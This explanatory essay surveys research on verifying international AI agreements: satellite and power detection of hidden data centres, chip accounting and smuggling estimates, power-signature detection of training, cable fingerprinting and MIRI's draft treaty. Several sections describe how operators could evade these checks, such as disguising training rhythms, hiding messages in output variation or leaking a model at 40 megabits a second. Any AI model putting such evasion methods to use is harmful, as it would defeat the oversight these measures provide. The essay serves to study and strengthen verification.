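Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre would have to be for a verifier to miss it. A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI developers use. They collected the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted them by purpose: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding unmonitored chips. They then used published data on buildings, cooling and electricity to judge at what size of site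 each group of measures would stop working.

They concluded that the measures for finding hidden chips would fail first. The table gives their ratings for three methods. Site sizes are in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, nobody hiding the site | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
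| Images from aircraft, nobody hiding the site | Permission to fly over | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records, nobody hiding the site | Help from the power company | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of the three, with active concealment | As above | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Satellites are good at finding data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because of the cooling equipment. Such a site gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers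 as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records become less useful for a similar reason. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, which is about enough to run 100 H100 chips, and millions of ordinary American businesses use a similar amount of power. If inspectors could visit 500 data centres a year, they would need less than three years to visit all those above 10 megawatts, but up to 60 years for all those above 0.1 megawatts.

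The rating for satellites depends heavily on one program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish the size limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But recognising data centres in a sample is easier than finding one in a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce many false leads.

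The post that announced the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, says that governments could probably enforce a pause in AI development as long as training takes more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A reader replied by quoting the paper's warning that active concealment makes it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence. This seriously limits the post's conclusion, since a state breaking an agreement would presumably try to hide the site.

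Koopmanschap and Barten still think that a site of 100,000 would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could in principle hide a large data centre under the sea, but that this would be much harder than hiding one on land.

Employees, building permits and sales records might reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. These sources are less useful for smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention.

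### Counting the world's chips

A verifier who can't find every data centre may still be able to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten attempt this with Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had looked only for very large data centres, and the ones it found held about 3 million of the chips, or 15 percent. But it had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

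A million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so it would be very hard to hide them all in one place. But a state could split them among ten sites of 100,000, or among a hundred sites of 10,000 that would each draw about 13 megawatts.

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If training used 40 percent of that capacity, a million chips would do 4 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A million H100s would reach the highest limit in about 29 days. A thousand, which is too few for satellites to find reliably, would reach the lowest limit in the same time.

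The unexplained million is a very rough figure. The 20.2 million "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, and a new chip can count as several of those. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its category of other owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 5 percent of the world total and as large as the whole unexplained million. Much of the unexplained million may belong to small companies that never had a reason to announce what they own.

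A more fundamental problem is that a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Koopmanschap and Barten use the unexplained million as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a government might build one with chips that belong to its own companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Either country could hide far more than its share of the unexplained million unless inspectors also counted the chips with known owners. The limit makes more sense for a country that owns few chips and would have to obtain them secretly.

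To rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a verifier would also have to account for the 20.2 million to within 0.05 percent. The gap in the US government's plutonium accounts is about 2.5 percent, 50 times as large. Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because a factory can number each one and inspectors can count them without measurement error. But nobody has made such a count. Epoch AI works out its totals from financial reports, company disclosures and similar sources.

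The task of tracing chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock of chips grew at that rate and 5 percent of it stayed untraced, 1 million untraced chips would become 2.5 million within a year.

An agreement could stop this growth by requiring every new chip to go to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that feasible because so few companies can make the chips. A verifier would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement. The hidden chips would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones, but better training methods would let them do more.

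China's own chip production complicates the plan because foreign suppliers' records would not include the finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026, which is a small part of the world's supply but matters more within China. To count these chips, the verifier would need access to Chinese factories, and China would probably want the same access to factories that supply the United States.

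### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling since then provides some evidence about how well governments can control where chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). This would be about a third of China's total and enough for six sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

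Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. For the first, it took reported cases of chips leaving legal channels, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted doubtful allegations and allowed for unreported cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because some cases contribute to both estimates and each depends on guesses about what investigators miss. Epoch AI thinks investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips. For every 100,000 chips detected, the total would be 125,000 at the higher rate and 1 million at the lower.

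Other estimates are smaller but also very uncertain. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. CNAS, a Washington research institute, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

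Some of the best evidence comes from comparing one set of records with another, as nuclear inspectors do. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is similar to what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for". It does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

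Customs records have a similar gap. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of computer servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison required no satellites or informants, but it came too late to stop the shipments.

These figures are a poor forecast of what would happen under an international agreement. The American rules bind sellers, but reselling the chips inside China is legal, and nobody keeps a register of where each chip is. If China joined an agreement, its officials would have to help find missing chips, though they might not. The more lasting problem is that a verifier would start with hundreds of thousands of chips whose destinations sellers and buyers have already tried to hide.

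### Comparison with uranium and microbes

A hidden data centre is most like a nuclear plant in what it needs from suppliers. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, a state can't easily replace them with something else, and large purchases leave records in several countries. Inspectors would therefore have a major advantage over those looking for biological weapons, which need no such distinctive supplies. Chips may even be easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

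Data centres, like biological facilities, have lawful uses that can serve as cover for forbidden work. Almost any country can explain why it wants a data centre, so finding cooling towers is no better proof of a violation than finding a fermenter.

AI training also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found in the Tehran workshop after its renovation. Once the chips are gone, an empty hall shows only that it once had a lot of power and cooling. The trained model is a computer file, which its owner can copy to another building in minutes or hours. Evidence of what happened would have to come from the chips, written records or people who worked there.

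A verifier might also have much less time to find a hidden data centre. Iraq hid its enrichment work for about nine years without making enough material for a bomb, whereas a large training run may take only a few months. If a site had a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of discovery during three months of training. A new data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build. Adding two years of construction at the same rate raises the chance to about 39 percent. Satellite images also reveal the most during construction, so the actual increase could be larger. The verifier would lose most of that time if the state put its chips into an existing building.

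Spreading the work over many small sites would hide most of the physical signs. Each site would have less heat to remove, ordinary cooling equipment and an electricity bill like its neighbours'. But each extra site would also add a chance of discovery. If 100 sites each had an independent 1 percent chance of being found, a verifier would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

However, finding one of 100 equal sites would reveal only 1 percent of the chips, and the owner could plausibly claim it was an ordinary small business. Inspectors looking for biological weapons work would face the same difficulty with a team in a university basement. The AI verifier would have one extra lead, because somebody had to buy and distribute tens of thousands of chips. Tracing the chips from the first site back to that buyer might expose the other 99 sites, if the sales records existed and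 the verifier had the right to see them.

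## Whether a declared data centre could hide forbidden AI training

Even if a verifier traced every chip to a known building, it would still have to find out what the chips were computing. The chips that train an AI model can also run the finished model to answer users' questions, which is called inference. If an agreement allowed inference but restricted large training runs, a data centre's work for millions of customers would be very good cover for a forbidden run.

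Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier who tested only the company's public products would learn nothing about models the company keeps to itself. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tests and fake the answers. The verifier therefore needs evidence from inside the data centre or from people who know what happens there.

### Six layers of checks

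Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into checking four claims:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the work the operator describes.
- They have the properties the rules require, such as a passing result on a safety test.
- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A violator would choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If the chance of exposure were 90 percent for three of the claims and 30 percent for the fourth, the violator would fake the fourth and face only a 30 percent risk.

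They propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four claims. The last column of the table follows from the strengths and weaknesses they list.

| Layer | What it checks | What it makes up for in other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Violations too small for power meters to reveal |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | AI chips that the verifier can't trust |
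| Power meters and similar sensors, with separate computers for analysis | Whether the declared work is reproducible and adds up to the measured use | Insecure chips that can't keep reliable records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about any of the four claims | Technical equipment that isn't ready or that the operator has defeated |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts are consistent | Staff who know something but don't volunteer it |
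| National intelligence | Any of the four claims, using informants, intercepted signals and hacking | A state that won't cooperate |

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of these layers, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and they expect operators could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violator has to involve and how loyal those people are.

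How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the six layers had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁶). The three that rely on people and intelligence would have about a 78 percent chance on their own. If those three all depended on the same few loyal employees, their combined chance could be as low as 40 percent.

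The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This spares small companies and home computers, but it also leaves out forbidden work that needs fewer chips.

### The Oxford scheme

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme with two main parts that combines some of these methods. States would install simple devices in data centres to record evidence of what the chips do. They would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where computers could examine an operator's secrets without showing them to either side.

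Cryptographic commitments link the two parts. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed it. An operator could therefore give the verifier commitments for its code, data and models at the time of the work, and keep the files until somebody wanted to check them.

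A data centre could produce the fingerprints in two ways. It could use the "confidential computing" features that some leading AI chips already have, which let parties run an agreed calculation on private data and see only the result. It could also put new devices in the network and enclose the computers, so that all traffic has to pass through equipment both sides have inspected. If it used both methods, a violator would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses.

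Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that training methods may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They still think states could verify rules on data centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited.

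They reach broadly the same conclusion as Baker and colleagues, but Miles Brundage worked on both reports, so the agreement is not fully independent.

### One training run, from report to check

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. A company declares a run that will use 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days. Inspectors have already counted the chips and installed the recording devices.

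Every hour of the run, the company saves a copy of the partly trained model and gives the verifier a fingerprint of it, along with fingerprints of the code and training data. This divides the run into 1,440 one-hour segments. The fingerprints are short strings, so the verifier learns almost nothing about the model from them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how a verifier could check such records by sampling. After the run, it chooses 50 segments at random. For each, the company sends the saved model, code and data to the neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, repeat the hour of training, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the company faked a share *s* of the segments, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one of them is

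1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If the company faked 5 percent of the segments, 50 checks would have about a 92 percent chance of including a faked one. To find misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence, the verifier would need about 3,200 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so sampling could work even for an enormous data centre.

Repeating 50 one-hour segments of work by 20,000 chips takes a million chip-hours, or about six weeks at a neutral site with 1,000 H100s. If the company saved its model every five minutes instead of every hour, repeating 50 segments would take about three and a half days. The checks would be just as likely to include a faked segment if the same share of segments were faked, but the company would have to store 12 times as many copies of the model.

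The verifier also has to check that the declared run used all the available computing time. Over the 60 days, the 20,000 chips had 28.8 million chip-hours. If the declared run accounts for 27 million, the company has to explain the other 1.8 million, or about 6 percent, just as a nuclear operator has to explain missing plutonium. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, but it could also hide an undeclared run. At 40 percent of the chips' full speed, 1.8 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than twice the reporting limit.

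Finally, computers at the neutral site test the finished model against the agreement's rules. Only the results leave the site, so the company can keep its model secret. The verifier can keep its test questions secret too, so that the company cannot train the model to pass them. A passing result is useful only if the test measures the danger the agreement is meant to prevent, and Baker and colleagues treat designing such a test as a separate unsolved problem.

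### Detecting training from the power supply

The previous example depends on many records from the company. A power meter on the supply cable would give the verifier independent evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a verifier could use such a meter to detect training at a site that had declared only inference as its main work.

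In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause roughly once a second to exchange results. They use about 30 percent less power during the pause, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. During inference, users' requests start and finish at different times, so power use varies irregularly.

Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated some. They adapted the training part of their simulation from an engineering model based on published measurements. They wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured power use. Each simulated site also ran some small training jobs, whether or not its main job was forbidden training.

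They divided the readings into windows of 300 seconds, and each window into 36 overlapping frames. For each frame, their program measures how strongly the power varies at different frequencies. It then looks for a path through the frames that follows one strong rhythm as it gradually speeds up or slows down. The score of a path is

(total strength of the rhythm − total penalty for changing frequency) / number of frames

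A real training rhythm gets a high score even if its speed drifts, because a path can follow it with only small penalties. A path through random variation has to jump between strong points, and the penalties for jumping lower its score. The alarm threshold is the score that 1 percent of innocent windows would exceed.

At that false alarm rate, the program detected training in every window when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and in 96 percent of windows at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is a modest requirement.

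These results assume the operator isn't trying to hide the training. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight general ways to disguise it, most of which had little effect on the program. The most effective disguise, a variant of one of the eight, hid 73 percent of the windows. But a small language model trained this way needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. A similar increase in a large run would almost double the number of chip-hours the operator had to hide from the other checks. Nobody has shown that the increase would be similar in a large run, and the test model had only 30 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

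#### Detection over a whole day

A day contains 288 windows of 300 seconds. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, so the verifier can't accuse an operator on the strength of one window. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence. For each window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and convert it into

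*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The method multiplies these values together over the day and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A suspicious window with *p* at 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row would raise an alarm. An ordinary window with *p* at 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the method raised three false alarms.

Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44 percent of training runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not catch many more, because the evidence did not grow on average for nearly all of the remaining 13 percent. Successive windows of a run are not independent, so a run whose rhythm happens to suit the disguise may look almost like permitted work in every window.

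#### What a power alarm would prove

An alarm shows that the site's power use follows a rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other workloads with a similar rhythm, including an ordinary scientific program and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Their classification rules misclassified each of the five as training in at least 97 percent of cases. The 1 percent false alarm rate therefore applies only when innocent work resembles the inference they simulated.

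The meter would be most useful at a site that had declared no large training, where an alarm would justify an inspection. It would be much less useful at a site allowed to train some models, because the verifier would have to work out which run had caused the rhythm and how large that run was. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the power supply could also weaken the signal, and an operator might have them for ordinary reasons. The verifier could place another meter closer to the chips, but this would make the inspection more intrusive.

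Tests on real chips give some support to the idea that power use can reveal training. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a sensor clamped to one chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. In another, readings from the chips' own sensors identified 98.2 percent of training, but only 43 to 87 percent when the experimenters disguised the hardest cases. Both experiments measured power much closer to the chip than a meter at the edge of a data centre would. Nobody has yet tested the method at a full-sized facility, so its detection rates are still predictions.

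### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A forbidden model is of limited use to its owner if neither the model nor its results can leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fitting a device to every data cable into or out of a data centre to fingerprint all the data that passes through. The verifier would keep the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data and produce any part of it on request. Computers at a separate site would then repeat the declared work and check that it produced the same data.

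An operator might try to hide messages in the timing of the data or in unused parts of its addressing information. The device would prevent much of this by sending data at fixed times and overwriting the unused parts with random values. The two sides would generate the random values together, so neither could choose them.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Each would copy and check what the other's equipment sends, using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computing. This way, the operator could confirm that the verifier receives only fingerprints.

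The device does not exist yet, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. They note that stock exchanges and armies already use similar components at high speed, and they expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months. They still need to show that the parts work together when people are trying to defeat the device.

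Storage would be a smaller obstacle. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, they estimate that the operator would have to keep at most 1,260 million gigabytes of data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost, and better data management could make storage much cheaper.

A more serious weakness is that an AI model can give different answers to the same input, because of small rounding differences between computers. A verifier therefore has to accept some variation, and an operator could use it to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could leak this way with each token, which is a word or part of a word. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, leaking a model of a trillion bytes would take less than three days.

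This is a worst case, in which the operator controls every answer and the chips run at full capacity. Engineers can already make some models repeat their answers exactly on the same hardware and software, and wider use of such methods could close most of the gap. But even a very slow leak could matter, because the useful result of a forbidden computation may be much smaller than the model that produced it. The device would not stop forbidden work inside the building, and it would be useless if the operator had another way to communicate. The verifier would therefore still need to check how the chips' time was used and guard the site.

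### Work divided among cloud providers

A customer could also rent computing from several companies and divide a forbidden run among them, so that each sees only a permitted amount of work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Their method depends on five assumptions:

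- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of a leading model.
- The providers can record how much computing each job uses and how much data its machines exchange, without reading the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Their procedure first compares each job with thresholds for total calculations, speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data. It classes a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. It then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. For example, 20 successive jobs of 6 × 10²⁴ calculations would each be well below a limit of 10²⁶, but their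 total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed it.

Adding unrelated activity to disguise a training job doesn't help the customer avoid the thresholds, because the training still needs just as much computing. The added activity may make the job look more innocent, but the procedure would still send it for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect few customers to run such large jobs.

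Seferis and Fist argue this but have not tested it on real customer records. Their method works only if training across separate sites requires a lot of communication. In the experiments they cite, researchers cut that communication by a factor of about 500, but with only four groups of eight chips and fairly small models. Seferis and Fist doubt that this reduction would be enough to hide a leading model's training. They concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end. Harack and colleagues plan for training across many sites to become practical, so they would put recording devices in small data centres as well as large ones.

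The assumptions about providers are reasonable for catching a private customer in a cooperative country. They are much weaker against a government, which could own the provider, invent customers or order the provider to leave jobs out of its reports. Other states would then need independent evidence of what the data centre did.

### Comparing records, as nuclear inspectors do

Krawec (2026) thinks the IAEA's practice of checking a state's reports against other sources would carry over to AI. Her paper, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail.

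The easiest nuclear safeguard to copy for AI is a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts correct the labels. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any government or company. Krawec considers voluntary reporting moderately feasible because AI companies already publish some information about their models' abilities and risks. The hardest safeguard to copy is the itemised inventory of nuclear material that states must submit for each facility. An AI version would list every chip and other major piece of equipment in a data centre, but somebody would need the authority to demand it.

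These ratings are her own judgements. The inventory, which she rates least feasible, would probably help most with a declared data centre. Suppose an operator lists 20,000 H100s but the manufacturer's records show 24,000 were delivered. If the other 4,000 were running there, the site would use about 5 megawatts more than it would with only the listed chips. Inspectors could compare the electricity records with the list and then count the chips. If they had only the operator's list, they would have no such discrepancy to investigate.

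### Secrets, suspect hardware and delay

Companies would worry that a verifier could steal their models, and governments would worry that it could learn about military work. The fingerprints and the neutral data centre are meant to prevent this, but both can fail. For example, if a fingerprint covers only one token, the verifier can calculate the fingerprints of all roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by fingerprinting longer stretches of output together.

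The neutral data centre is a larger risk because it would handle every member's secrets, making it an exceptionally attractive target for spies. Its owners would have to keep one another out as well as everyone else. Harack and colleagues admit that the centre still needs a realistic plan. They suggest that states keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment. They also suggest that armies might use data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret place. This would help protect a base's location, but inspectors would then have to rely on equipment they could no longer visit.

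Baker and colleagues add that a verification system could give whoever runs it too much information and power. Equipment that can shut down chips as well as monitor them is especially dangerous, so they would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

A second objection is that the monitoring equipment might be rigged. A state may suspect that a rival's chips contain a secret way to falsify records, and the rival may suspect that the verifier's devices are there to spy. Nobody can fully inspect the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose keeping the monitoring devices simple and making them with older manufacturing methods, which both sides could supervise. The optical splitters reduce the need for trust further because they leave each side in control of its own processors. A power meter avoids most of the problem, provided the verifier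 owns it and can tell if somebody has tampered with it.

These replies are fairly convincing for separate devices, but less convincing for security features inside AI chips. Those features could give the most exact record of what happened, but they also require the most trust in the manufacturer.

The choice between new chip features and separate devices also affects how soon an agreement could start. New chip features would take several years to design, produce and spread through the world's data centres. Harack and colleagues think companies could design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months of focused work. This seems optimistic for a complete system, since they also say the cost and difficulty of using the network devices at scale are unknown, and states would still have to build the neutral data centre.

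Until the equipment is ready, a verifier would depend mainly on staff and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, though they value it as a second source that states could set up quickly. If an agreement took effect before then, a violator could finish a large training run unless somebody who knew about it was willing to talk.

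## Whether bans and penalties could restrain AI development

As long as inspectors can't reliably tell what a building full of chips is computing, an agreement could ban keeping that many chips where inspectors can't monitor them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on this principle for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

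### Making unregistered chips illegal

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so repeating that run would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

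To enforce these limits, the treaty would prohibit any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a single cluster of the permitted size would be little use for a forbidden run.

The rule treats chips much as the 1946 plan treated uranium mines. If inspectors found 50 H100s in an unregistered basement, the owner would be in violation even if the chips were only forecasting the weather. Unlike that plan, MIRI's treaty would let countries and companies continue most of the work under supervision. A hidden data centre would therefore have no lawful purpose to claim, but the monitored ones would still contain plenty of lawful work that could disguise forbidden work, and inspectors there would have to distinguish training from inference.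 Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would replace some of the visits with tamper-resistant chip features once those existed.

How well the rule worked would depend on how many owners broke it by mistake. AI chips have so many lawful uses that a university or a drug company could easily own more than 16, and each would have to move its chips to a monitored site or accept inspectors. Suppose 20,000 owners had to register and 2 percent failed to because they misunderstood the rule or never heard of it. That would leave 400 innocent unregistered clusters. If a deliberate violator had another 100, only one in five of the unregistered clusters would belong to it. All 500 would be illegal, and a court could fine their owners without investigating further. But a government deciding whether to accuse a rival of a secret programme would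 want to know what a cluster was doing. The innocent share should shrink as owners learn the rule, which is a good reason to start registration well before anyone relies on it.

The rule also provides no way to find the clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten thought satellites could find undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the proposed registration threshold.

#### Restricting research as well

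A limit on chips gets weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of 3 a year, then in a little over four years a training run of 10²² calculations, small enough to need no approval, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ produces now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They worry that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, so their proposed treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

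Scher and colleagues would check compliance with the research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the problem seems too similar to verifying a ban on biological weapons for much confidence. A small team can do some of the restricted research in an ordinary office, and it would look a lot like research the treaty would permit, such as work on self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their reason for doing it anyway is sound, but it means that how long the treaty lasts depends on the part that is hardest to verify.

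### Training spread over many small clusters

MIRI's draft always prohibited people from linking small clusters to do a forbidden training run. This rule is harder to enforce than a ban on owning a big cluster because, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges, someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

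In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit. A cluster would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power was below the first limit. Memory restricts the size of the model that a cluster can train, and some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many clusters.

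Doubling the cost might stop a company but probably not a rich government that expected AI to decide the balance of power, so the increase in the number of sites matters more. If each site ran the same independent risk of being found, and a network had a 30 percent chance of losing at least one site to discovery, a network five times as large would have an 83 percent chance. Inspectors who found one site would still have to connect it to the others. The real increases could also be quite different, because MIRI's figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to training runs of a size nobody has tried this way.

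MIRI thinks a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. The treaty's members would locate most existing chips at the start, the United States and China could demand inspections, and any of the technicians needed to visit tens of thousands of sites might talk. This looks optimistic, because chips are smuggled, states have never used their right to demand challenge inspections of chemical sites, and the Soviet Union long kept its huge biological weapons programme secret. MIRI's full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), concludes that existing technical measures are not enough by themselves, but that combining chip registries with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work would make it possible to monitor such training again.

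If the memory limit failed, governments could lower the size at which registration begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Registration would also cover more innocent owners.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews work by Mueller, who raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. This would be right if people could train dangerous models on any computers they liked, but so far they have needed specialised chips from a small number of factories. It is unclear whether training with little communication between sites can keep up with the leading models. If it can, the review warns, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

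### What a hidden project could gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has examined how much a state would gain from an undetected AI project. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement under which countries develop AI more slowly and share their research. In one branch, a state hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and lawful developers use roughly half of them for AI research and development.

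The hidden project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that lawful developers put into the same kind of work. If progress depended on computing power alone, a task that took them one day would take the hidden project more than six months. This reduces *G*, the gain from successful cheating in the deterrence inequality, so the same risk of punishment deters more.

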